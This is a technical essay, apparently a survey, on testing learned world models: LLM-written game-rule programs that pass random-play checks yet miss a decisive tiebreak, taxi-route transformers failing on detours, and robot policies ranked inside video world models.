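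This is a sound objection to letting an unchecked simulator choose the test states. It is much weaker if engineers compute an outer bound, a set large enough to include every state the real robot could reach. Suppose they have established that the gap is at most 1 centimetre per step anywhere within 50 centimetres of the path, and that later steps don't amplify earlier errors. A robot that starts on the path is within 1 centimetre of it after the first step. That is inside the measured zone, so the same limit applies to the second step, and after 20 steps the robot is within 20 centimetres of the path. The argument relies on the model only inside the measured zone, so for a 60-step plan it would stop after 50 steps, when the bound reaches the edge of the zone.

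Before each step, ForeReach checks that the tube is still inside the region where the Lipschitz bound applies. The reasoning isn't circular, because it goes forward one step at a time. But it depends on the 1-centimetre limit holding between the measurements as well as at them, which is again the Lipschitz assumption and cannot be established from the data.

Physical limits can sometimes give an outer bound on the states a robot can reach, without any simulator. Commands to the wheeled robots in the Robotarium were limited to 0.2 metres per second. If the motors cannot exceed the commanded speed and nothing pushes the robot, it will be within 2 metres of its starting point after 10 seconds. Such a bound is often too wide to prove that a plan is safe, but engineers can use it to decide where to measure.

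Another reply is to monitor the robot in use, checking at each step whether its motion matches the prediction and whether it is still in the measured region. Huang and colleagues list measurements made during deployment among the kinds of additional information that their impossibility result leaves out. A monitor can detect that an assumption has failed, but only after the robot has made the unexpected move, so the robot needs enough room and time to stop safely, which Ariane 5 did not have. If engineers used Λ as the alarm threshold for the wheeled robots, the 0.5% of steps that may exceed it could set off an average of one alarm every 200 steps even if nothing had changed.

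The remaining option is not to certify a plan. With only 25 measurements of the simulated car, ForeReach failed to certify about half of the safe plans in the corridor. When this happens so often, an engineer who needs the robot to work will be tempted to overrule the program or give it a smaller Lipschitz bound.

Taking measurements in the regions that a policy's plans visit is safer. Huang and colleagues also tested ForeReach on 20-step plans from a learned policy. It rejected 5% of the plans in the quarter closest to existing measurements and 96% in the quarter farthest away. It certified 69.5% of the safe plans with 400 measurements spread over a fixed grid, and 97.1% with the same number placed in the regions the plans visited.

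## Game rules written by a language model: tests by random play that miss a decisive rule

A program can reproduce the rules of a board game exactly, whereas a robot simulator is always approximate. Such a program is also easy to test, because a computer can play thousands of random games and compare the program with the real rules at every move. But a program can pass this test and still cause a player that relies on it to lose, because random moves and good moves lead to different positions.

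In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write a game's rules as a Python program, then ran an ordinary search algorithm on the program to choose moves. In nine of the ten games they tried, this method did at least as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In July 2026, Aguilar Martín repeated the method in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* and asked whether a program that passes the acceptance test is good enough to plan with.

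### From written rules to a playing program

His version of the method has five steps:

1. A language model from the GPT-5 family receives the written rules and the records of about 40 random games.
2. It writes functions that give the starting position, the legal moves, the position after each move and the final result.
3. A referee program with the true rules checks every recorded move. If the new program gets any move wrong, the language model receives an error message and revises the program, up to five times, against the same games.
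4. A program that reproduces every move passes.
5. A planner uses the program to choose moves in real games, which the referee runs on the true rules.

The planner is Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it plays several hundred games inside the program, favoring moves that have scored well, and then makes the move it has tried most. Using a program written by GPT-5.4-mini, the planner beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1 at Connect Four.

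The planner searches using only the program and never consults the true rules. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller language models to write such programs. It states that search can begin immediately, "assuming a semantically correct GameCWM" (a game code world model). In Aguilar Martín's pipeline, only the acceptance test checks that assumption.

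### Small games in which passing was enough

Aguilar Martín first tried three games: tic-tac-toe on a 6-by-6 board, an abstract game called Trike, and army5x5a, a small chess-like game from the DeepMind study. Two language models wrote 30 programs between them, and 23 passed. These programs were almost as accurate on the positions the planner visited as on the random games, differing by at most 0.8 percentage points.

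Aguilar Martín's exhaustive check of ordinary tic-tac-toe covered every reachable state and 16,167 possible moves. All 880 mismatches concerned legal moves in finished games, which a planner never requests. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, has only 12 situations in which a player must make a decision. The chance that 80 random games miss any of them is at most 0.28%, so an error in one would almost certainly show up. Trike has more than 3 million reachable positions, and checking them all would take a lot of computation, so the result for Trike covers only the positions that came up.

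He then looked for a rule that good players trigger often and random players rarely do. He found none in Connect Four, where random players also trigger whatever a planner can force. The added rules that clearly changed the outcome came up in 12% to 38% of random games. Even if a rule comes up in only 12% of games, a test of 40 random games would miss it just 0.6% of the time. Rules that came up in 3% or fewer of random games had little or no effect.

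Army5x5a is different, because competent players reach its limit of 100 moves far more often than random players do.

### A tiebreak that random games rarely trigger

A player wins army5x5a by capturing the opponent's general. If both generals survive to the move limit, the game is a draw. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces. Random players reached the limit in about 5% of games, mostly with equal numbers of pieces. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 games (2.5%).

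The preprint reports that the tiebreak decides about half of competent games, meaning games played by the same planner on the true rules. This is hard to reconcile with two of its other measurements, in which 43% and 27.5% of competent games reached the limit, because the tiebreak cannot decide a game that ends earlier. Even 27.5% is far above the 5% for random games.

Suppose the written rules omit the tiebreak, so the program scores every game that reaches the limit as a draw. If none of the 40 random games ends in a decisive tiebreak, the program reproduces them with 100% accuracy and passes the test. During play, the planner then scores a position with fewer pieces near the limit as a draw, so it has no reason to avoid that position.

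To measure the effect of this omission alone, Aguilar Martín wrote the faulty program by hand. It was identical to the true game except for the missing tiebreak. He ran 4,800 games, with 600 simulated games before each move and draws counted as half a win:

| Player, against a planner using the true rules | Games | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner using the true rules | 2,400 | 0.495 | 0.475 to 0.515 |
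| Planner using the program without the tiebreak | 2,400 | 0.404 | 0.384 to 0.424 |

The difference of 0.091 is how much a planner loses in the real game by planning on a faulty model. It ranged from zero, in two of the 20 batches of games, to 0.19. An analysis that treats each batch as a single observation still puts the overall difference between 0.065 and 0.117.

This fault barely lowers average accuracy, because the few positions the program gets wrong are averaged with thousands it gets right. The program still agrees with the true rules on at least 98% of the positions the planner visits.

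The 20 programs that GPT-5.4-mini itself wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Ten were tested on random games that included a decisive tiebreak, and all ten failed. Of the other ten, nine passed and one failed because it could not reproduce even the basic game. The nine that passed had a win rate of 0.345, compared with 0.499 for the true rules in the same batches. Part of that larger loss probably comes from other mistakes, since programs written from the complete rules also scored slightly below the true game.

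The experiment shows that a faulty program can pass random-play tests and then lose. It cannot show how often this happens, because Aguilar Martín chose the game and designed the rule to produce the effect after Connect Four had not produced it.

### The danger formula

A missing rule does harm if the random games never trigger it and the planner then loses games because of it. The first of these has the probability (1 − r)^N worked out for the cart, where r is now the chance that one random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games. The second is the play cost, κ. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

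danger = κ × (1 − r)^N

The factor (1 − r)^N is proved, provided the random games are independent. The play cost is a measurement, and it depends on the game, the planner and the opponent. Using κ = 0.091, the formula gives these expected losses, in percentage points of win rate:

| r | 20 games | 40 games | 80 games | 300 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5.6% | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
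| 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.1% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.67% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

These are averages over many programs that omit the rule, including the ones that fail the test and do no harm. A program that omits the rule and has already passed costs the full 9.1 points, however many games it passed on. (Aguilar Martín's own table uses a rounded play cost of 0.12, so its figures are about a third higher.)

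The values of r come from changing the move limit, because a lower limit makes tiebreaks more common. The table assumes that changing the limit does not affect the play cost. Results from this game give that assumption some support. When the limit rose from 30 moves to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent games that reached it showed no clear trend. The assumption may fail in another game, or with a planner that searches less deeply.

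The formula also assumes that testers do not keep drawing new games until a program passes. In one experiment, the language model got 120 new random games after each revision and stopped once its program reproduced a whole batch. A single batch misses the tiebreak 4.6% of the time, but with up to seven batches the chance that at least one misses it is about 28%. Six of 20 programs by the smaller language model and three of 20 by the larger one passed this way without implementing the tiebreak.

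### Examples did not supply the missing rule

If the random games contain no decisive tiebreak, no learner can recover the rule from them, because a program with the rule and one without it give identical results on every recorded move. Aguilar Martín gave the language models 54 real moves on which the tiebreak decided the game and let them revise their programs 12 times, but the programs still lacked the rule. With 120 artificial positions, some of which could never arise in play, the accuracy of the larger model's program fell to 0.4%.

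In a larger run, two models wrote 120 programs from batches of 40 to 200 random games, and all 120 lacked the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages in his procedure left out the results the true game would have given. He corrected this and tried 12 more programs. They also lacked the tiebreak, though nine of them got almost everything else right.

When the written rules included the tiebreak, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt, so the simplest repair is to complete the rules. Aguilar Martín tested only a few programs written by models outside the GPT-5 family, so a stronger model might still infer the tiebreak from examples.

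### Beacon: a wrong guess about hidden information

In games with hidden information, the program also needs an inference function, which lists the hidden states that fit what a player has seen. Aguilar Martín first looked for undetected errors of this kind in poker, but random games already covered nearly all the situations that competent players reach. Random players seldom reach long betting sequences, but these come from repeated raising, which good players mostly avoid.

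He then built a game called Beacon, in which good players last longer than random ones. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. The players take turns, eight each, choosing between two moves. One move is safe and the other loses immediately. Which one is safe depends on the player's type and the number of turns taken. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type. If only one guesses correctly, that player wins. Otherwise the game is a draw. A single safe move reveals the type of the player who made it, so two players with correct programs always draw.

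The faulty program infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round and then reverses it. Random play reaches that round only if the two sides together pick the safe move 16 times, which happens in 1 game in 65,536. In a test of 2,000 random games, the program made no mistakes in 8,156 checks. It then lost all 1,200 games against a correct program, while two correct programs drew all 1,200 games against each other.

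The drop in score is proved as well as measured. The faulty program loses with all four combinations of types, from either seat, so it scores 0 instead of ½. A test of 2,000 random games misses the final round 97% of the time, so the danger is 0.5 × 0.97, or 0.485. If each player had four turns instead of eight, one random game in 256 would reach the final round, and the same test would almost certainly catch the error.

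Beacon has almost no strategy, and Aguilar Martín wrote both the game and the error by hand. The example proves that such a failure is possible, but it is not evidence that the failure occurs in natural games.

Some errors would go undetected no matter how many of these games were played. In another experiment, he hid the centre square of tic-tac-toe from both players but left this out of the written rules. The resulting program scored 100% on the test of moves, but it was right about what a player can see in only 2% of cases. The test compared complete positions before and after each move, so it never ran the function that contained the error.

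### One game by a reference planner

Aguilar Martín caught the error in Beacon by replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a reference planner, which used the same search method as the deployed planner but ran on the true rules. The reference planner always survives to the final round. The test now found four mismatches in 8,190 checks, so the faulty program failed.

This remedy requires a correct program for the game. A researcher has one because it serves as the referee, but someone who asks a language model to write the rules because no program exists does not. Records of expert games might be enough, but if the game has hidden information, they must include what each player could not see. Lehrach and colleagues also studied records that lacked this information, and there they had to drop the checks on hidden states and test only whether the program could reproduce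 what the player had observed.

The reference planner must also reach the positions where the error occurs. In Beacon it does so every time, so one game is enough. If the tiebreak in army5x5a decided a quarter of reference games, 11 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with about 117 random games. A different competent player might reach positions that the reference planner never does. If the one reference game had shown no error, we could have concluded with 95% confidence only that such games expose an error at most 95% of the time.

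The program under test should not choose the reference games, because a planner running on faulty rules might avoid the positions where those rules are wrong. Aguilar Martín therefore did not use the program in this step.

He also searched the true game directly for a position where the program was wrong, starting each time from the deepest position reached so far. The search needed no reference planner and found the error after 17 positions. It was quick because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game, which leaves only one branch to follow. In most games the number of branches grows exponentially.

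In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also concentrate testing on the steps that matter. They point out that success at a long task often depends on a few transitions, such as logging in to a website, and errors elsewhere may be irrelevant. Their method certifies one transition at a time. It gives an agent a choice between goals and uses the agent's choices to estimate the probability the agent assigns to that transition. If the agent's success rate on goals with up to 50 stages is within 5% of the best possible, and the true probability is 50%, the estimate is off by at most 2.5 percentage points. This method also needs a reference, because it takes the true probability as an input.

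### A taxi model that fails on detours

Two years before Aguilar Martín's preprint, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in a different kind of model in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the transformers learned to predict the next direction. The three sets of training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

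On ordinary tests, all three networks ranked a legal turn first nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid. Vafa and colleagues give an example of why legal moves are weak evidence. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without seeing the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

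They then forced the taxis off course. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn. For random detours they picked the new turn at random, and for adversarial detours they used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
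|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered distances | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered distances | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-path training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so at a 1% detour rate about a third of such routes would include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by about 30 percentage points, so a single detour probably invalidated most of the routes that had one.

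Neither random nor skilled behaviour is the better sample in general. In army5x5a, random games missed positions that good play reaches. For the taxis, efficient routes missed the situations that a detour creates, and training on random walks produced a much more robust network. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificial games coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

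Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk network was far from having recovered the street map. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues proposed another test, in which they retrain a network on many small artificial data sets and check whether what it learns each time fits the true structure of the world.

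Other researchers have changed how the networks are trained. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest-path routes to evaluate networks trained to predict several steps ahead. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next direction, to encourage it to keep a compact record of where the taxi is.

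*World Modeling in Transformers*, a September 2026 preprint by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, disputes the conclusion about the map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the random-walk network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to represent a neighbouring intersection, the network chose the right move for that intersection in 93% of 200 trials. They argue that the network has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's location.

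The model loses track of the taxi's location mostly in states that training almost never covers. Its internal signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the correct one becomes weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary routes, but 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. Adversarial detours lead to these states by repeatedly sending taxis away from their destinations. At a 75% detour rate, Beckmann and colleagues measured a success rate of 63.1%, which rose to 71.9% when they strengthened the correct location signal.

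This evidence favors the random-walk network but not the other two. In the other two, the researchers could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, and the success rates at the same detour rate were 0.0% and 0.2%. The training routes also mattered more than the training method. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk networks, one of them trained with the method of Teoh and colleagues. The one trained with that method represented the streets more accurately, but its success rate on detours was only slightly higher, at 78.5% against 77.5%. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding training routes that pass through the long, distant states where the failures occur.

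## Ranking robot policies inside a learned world model

The taxi networks and the board-game programs are small world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. Robotics laboratories now train much larger ones on video. Given a camera image and a robot's next movements, such a model generates the images the camera would record. Without using a robot, a laboratory can connect a policy to the model and count how often the policy succeeds.

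The policies under test take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and output arm movements. Comparing them on real robots is slow because distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 290 trials of each policy by the usual statistical standards, and someone has to reset the table after every trial. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that some safety tests would also endanger people or the robot. Conventional physics simulators avoid the danger, but engineers must build a digital copy of every object, soft objects are hard to simulate, and matching the simulated images to the real camera can take months.

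In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue that a single learned model could in principle evaluate any policy on any task, because all tasks and policies share one physical world. But the model learns from recordings of particular policies and human operators, and a new policy may reach states that don't appear in those recordings.

### Simulated trials and real ones

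A simulated trial usually has four steps:

1. The model receives a real image of the starting scene, and the policy receives the same image and the instruction.
2. The policy chooses its next movements, and the model generates the images that should follow.
3. The policy chooses again from the generated images, and the loop continues to the end of the trial.
4. A person or a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, decides whether the robot completed the task.

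In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a large video model using 1,400 real robot runs. They compared four policies on a two-armed robot with tasks such as clearing a table and passing a block between its arms, and ran more than 1,000 real trials. On three of the tasks, the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates averaged 0.942, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. The correlation for a physics simulator built to copy the real scenes was 0.411.

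Another measure is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any policy the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. If three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 20% of the time and the model swaps the top two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average about 0.07. The mean was 0.044 for WorldEval and 0.261 for the physics simulator.

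Four policies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random ranking would be exactly right about 4% of the time. WorldEval had no rank violations on two of the three tasks, which is much less likely to happen by luck. But the result depended heavily on how the model received the actions. Li and colleagues fed it signals from inside each policy's own network. With two other ways of encoding the actions, the correlations were −0.33 and −0.86, so the better policies tended to look worse.

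The Gemini Robotics Team tested eight versions of one policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. The whole study included over 1,600 real trials. The simulator, based on Google's video model Veo, ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

The team then changed the starting scenes with an image editor and recreated the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions. The generated videos also showed why the policy failed with unfamiliar objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

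The same method exposed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside. The team repeated both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. One real trial is enough to confirm a failure found this way. A safe result in the model is much weaker evidence, because the model may generate a safe outcome where the real one would be dangerous.

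The Veo simulator had trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The trials lasted only eight seconds, and the team says that generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more is an unsolved problem.

### When a poor policy looks better than a good one

Quevedo and colleagues, whose method was later called WorldGym, first compared their world model with LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, instead of a real robot. They tested OpenVLA, an open-source policy that had also generated some of the model's training data, and then made it worse by adding random noise to its actions.

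| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success predicted by the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| With low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| With medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| With high noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model preserved the order of the four task groups and of the three noisy policies. But it ranked the policy with low noise above the original. On a simple average of the four task groups, the original succeeds about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The policy with low noise succeeds 50% of the time in the world model, 8 points above the original, but in LIBERO it is 58 points below. The 50% figure has a standard error of 15 points, so chance could explain the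 reversal but is unlikely to explain why such a large drop disappeared.

The model underestimated the success of familiar behaviour and overestimated that of unfamiliar behaviour. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that it is more likely to generate false successes when the actions differ from those in its training data. It reproduced arm movements well but sometimes made an orange disappear or turned one object into another, perhaps because few training frames showed contact with objects.

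Later versions of the test use real robots as the reference. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), WorldGym's current suite has 17 tasks, each with ten starting images, and compares predicted success with published results from a real robot. Because each policy reacts to the generated images, it may take different actions in different world models.

### Where the error in a policy's value comes from

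A short calculation shows which of a model's errors affect a policy's score. Let γ be the discount factor, between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. Let J(π) be the expected total discounted reward of policy π in the real world, Ĵ(π) the model's prediction of that total, and V̂(s) its prediction of the total from state s onward.

Suppose the robot takes one real step from state s with action a, and the rest of the run happens in the model. Compared with a run entirely in the model, the value changes by the one-step error

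b(s, a) = r − r̂ + γ(E[V̂(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)]),

where r and r̂ are the real and predicted rewards, E averages over the real next states s′, and Ê averages over the predicted ones.

Now let H_k be the value of a run whose first k steps are real and whose remaining steps are in the model. H_0 is Ĵ(π), and H_k approaches J(π) as k grows. Going from H_k to H_(k+1) replaces one model step with a real step, at a state the policy has reached in the real world, and this adds γ^k times the expected one-step error there. Adding up all the replacements gives

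J(π) − Ĵ(π) = E[b(s₀, a₀)] + γE[b(s₁, a₁)] + γ²E[b(s₂, a₂)] + …

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). The sum is therefore a weighted average of the one-step errors, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ):

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = (average of b over the policy's real occupancy) / (1 − γ).

Here occupancy discounts later steps by γ. This is the simulation identity, a standard result. Two preprints, *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) and *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), both prove it. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so an average error of 0.002 per step becomes an error of 0.2 in the policy's value.

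The average weights each state by how often the evaluated policy visits it, so an error in a state the policy never enters, such as the error at cell 500 of the track, does not affect the average.

### Errors that cancel in a ranking

Ranking two policies requires only the difference between their values. Suppose policy A is worth 70 points and policy B 60, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If the model underestimates the reward by 0.2 points per step for both policies, both estimated values are 0.2 / (1 − γ) = 20 points too low, and A still ranks first. If the error for B is only 0.05 points per step, B's estimate is just 5 points too low, and B wrongly ranks first with 55 points to A's 50.

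| | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 70 | 60 | A |
| Model, 0.20 too low per step for both | 50 | 40 | A |
| Model, 0.20 too low for A and 0.05 for B | 50 | 55 | B |

The model that ranks the policies wrongly is more accurate than the other model, because it has the same error for policy A and a smaller error for policy B.

A constant error cancels even if the policies visit completely different states. If the shared error varies from state to state, the policies also have to spend their time in similar places. Ariq and Ahmad derive a limit on the error in the difference between two policies:

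(ε_A + ε_B + range of the shared error × difference in occupancy) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_A and ε_B are upper bounds on the part of the one-step error specific to each policy, and the difference in occupancy ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. If there are no policy-specific errors, the shared error varies by 0.1 points across states and the occupancies differ by 0.3, then the error in the predicted lead is at most 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 points. A policy predicted to lead by more than 3 points is therefore the better one.

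This helps explain the results of the robot policy studies. The Veo simulator underestimated eight versions of the same policy, and errors that similar policies share cancel when the policies are compared. In the LIBERO comparison, the model underestimated the original policy by about 24 points and overestimated the low-noise policy by 41 points. Because these errors had opposite signs, they added up to a 65-point error in the difference between the two policies.

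### Tiny errors that reverse a choice and huge ones that do no harm

Zhu and colleagues give two examples in which the size of a model's prediction error is a bad guide to its usefulness. In the first, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another slightly less, say 49.5%. The model predicts 50.5% for the second action. Its largest error is one percentage point, yet it ranks the wrong action first. Even a tiny error can reverse the ranking if the two success rates are close enough, but the loss from choosing the wrong action shrinks with the error. Here, the loss is only half a percentage point of success.

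In the opposite example, the next state has two parts, such as whether a cup reaches the tray and whether a lamp is on, and only the cup affects the reward. The model gets the cup's probabilities exactly right but always gets the lamp wrong, so it never predicts the complete state correctly. Its error is the largest possible by the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, but every policy has the same value in the model as in reality.

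The same model can also be reliable for some comparisons but not others. If one action succeeds 25% of the time, a second close to 25% and a third 75%, a slightly inaccurate model can reliably rank the third above the first but may put the first two in the wrong order.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measured this effect in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers describing the state matter for the task, and the other six describe distractions such as a changing colour. Two models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other. A planner reached the goal 97% of the time using the model with errors mainly in the distractions, but 37% of the time using the model with errors mainly in the numbers that matter.

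Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the grid. Their attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model did not work well. Relevance also changed with the task. When they made one of the colours determine which of two goals was safe, an error that had been harmless became important.

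### Forty-five policies and eight real audits

Ariq and Ahmad tested rankings on a larger scale with two simulated figures, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. A physics simulator stood in for the real world. For each task, they trained policies with three algorithms and three random seeds, and saved five versions from each training run, for a total of 45 policies per task. They fitted a world model to 500,000 recorded transitions, then ran each policy 128 times in the model and 50 times in the simulator, with 500 steps per run.

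Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. It is the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The 45 policies form 990 pairs, so, ignoring ties, the model ranked about 19 pairs in the wrong order for the cheetah and 99 for the walker.

Errors cancelled much more for the walker than for the cheetah. Among policies from the same training run, the error in the difference between two policies was 11% of their separate errors combined for the walker and 67% for the cheetah. Ariq and Ahmad had expected closely related policies to be the easiest to rank. This was true of the walker, where the model put 4.4% of pairs from the same run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from different seeds. But for the cheetah, errors cancelled least between policies from the same run.

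A laboratory usually wants the best policy, but a ranking that is good overall can still put the wrong one first. When Ariq and Ahmad chose the walker policy with the highest predicted score, their normalised measure of the loss from that choice rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. With more candidates, the model is more likely to overrate at least one of them.

They then checked the model's choices with audits, which run two policies from the same starting condition in both the model and the real environment. The errors are used to correct the predicted gap between them. The method eliminates a policy only if a confidence interval based on these runs shows that another is better. With two or four audits, it certified no decisions on either task. With eight, it certified 13.2% of decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker.

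One reason is that the intervals are built to hold for every pair of policies and at any stopping time. With eight policies and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 22 audits of a pair before the interval is narrower than the range of error assumed at the start. The intervals contained the true difference more than 99.7% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Using the same starting conditions for both policies helped very little. The correlation between the policies' errors was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker, because different policies soon reach different states.

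The audits improved the choice of walker policy even without certification. The table compares them with successive halving, which tests the candidates in the real environment, without using the model, and repeatedly drops the worse half.

| Real runs | Loss, world model with audits | Loss, successive halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | n/a |
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

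The model was most useful when real runs were scarce. With 64 runs, the laboratory would have done better without it. For the cheetah, the model alone already had a loss below 0.001, so real runs could improve little on it.

### Training a policy inside the model

The rankings so far concern policies trained outside the world model. Training a policy inside the model is also possible and takes few resources, but it changes which of the model's errors matter.

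Suppose a laboratory has many policies that would all score 60 points in reality, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best predicted score among 10 policies will be about 68 on average, and among 1,000 about 76. Testing more policies in the model raises the best prediction without producing a better policy. Training is a much longer search, because each update changes the policy to raise its predicted score, whether the increase comes from a real improvement or an error in the model.

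Training also changes which states the policy visits, so data that covers the original policy's states well may not cover the states it visits after enough updates. The average in the simulation identity then includes states where nobody has compared the model with reality. Zhu and colleagues calculate how quickly an old check can become uninformative. If a new policy chooses differently from the checked one at most 1% of the time in each state, their occupancies may differ by up to 50% at the 50th step. By the 100th step the limit is 100%, so the old check guarantees nothing there. It also guarantees nothing about actions it never included.

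Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies for each task and trained them for 500 more updates inside the frozen model. The policies' real returns fell by an average of 22.4 points for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker. Their predicted returns fell too, by 4.6 and 17.5 points, whereas in the usual pattern predicted returns rise as real ones fall. So the training itself went badly, and the model predicted only part of the decline.

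For one cheetah policy, the real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. The preprint gives 115.5 as the highest real return for that task and does not explain the discrepancy, so these figures may be on a different scale. On any common scale, the real return would still fall sharply while the prediction barely changed. Two or four audits detected none of the failures. Eight detected two-thirds of the cheetah failures and none of the walker failures.

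A world model's errors may be hard to see in the states it generates. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) describe predictions that look ordinary but could never occur, such as an agent passing through a wall. The model then uses the impossible state to predict the next one. They trained a detector on real transitions. When given one impossible prediction and one correct one, the detector rated the impossible one as more suspicious up to 80% of the time. That is useful for deciding where to collect data, but too unreliable to replace a real test.

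Some recent work therefore tests policies outside the learned world model they were trained in. *World-Gymnast* (2026) tests them on real robot arms, and *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tests them in the original simulator.

### Actions missing from the data

More recordings of the same behaviour may not fix these errors. Suppose a robot's hand is x centimetres from a cup, and a command u changes the distance to x + u. A skilled operator always halves the distance by commanding u = −0.5x. Every recording fits both the true rule and a rule in which the next distance is 0.5x whatever the command, so more of this operator's data can't show which is right. Under the second rule, the hand moves towards the cup by itself, so a policy that does nothing would appear to succeed.

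*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a model can recover the real effects of actions. One is that the actions must vary even when the state stays the same. The direction in which they vary least limits what the model can learn, and the possible error for untried actions grows in inverse proportion to the variation in that direction.

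A learned model can still make large errors when the actions in its data vary only a little. Suppose the hand is x centimetres away and the operator's command u varies randomly by about 0.1 centimetres around −0.5x. The model learns that the next distance is 0.75x + 0.5u. Its typical error on the operator's data is only 0.05 centimetres. But if the hand is 10 centimetres away and the robot does nothing, the model predicts a distance of 7.5 centimetres, an error of 2.5 centimetres.

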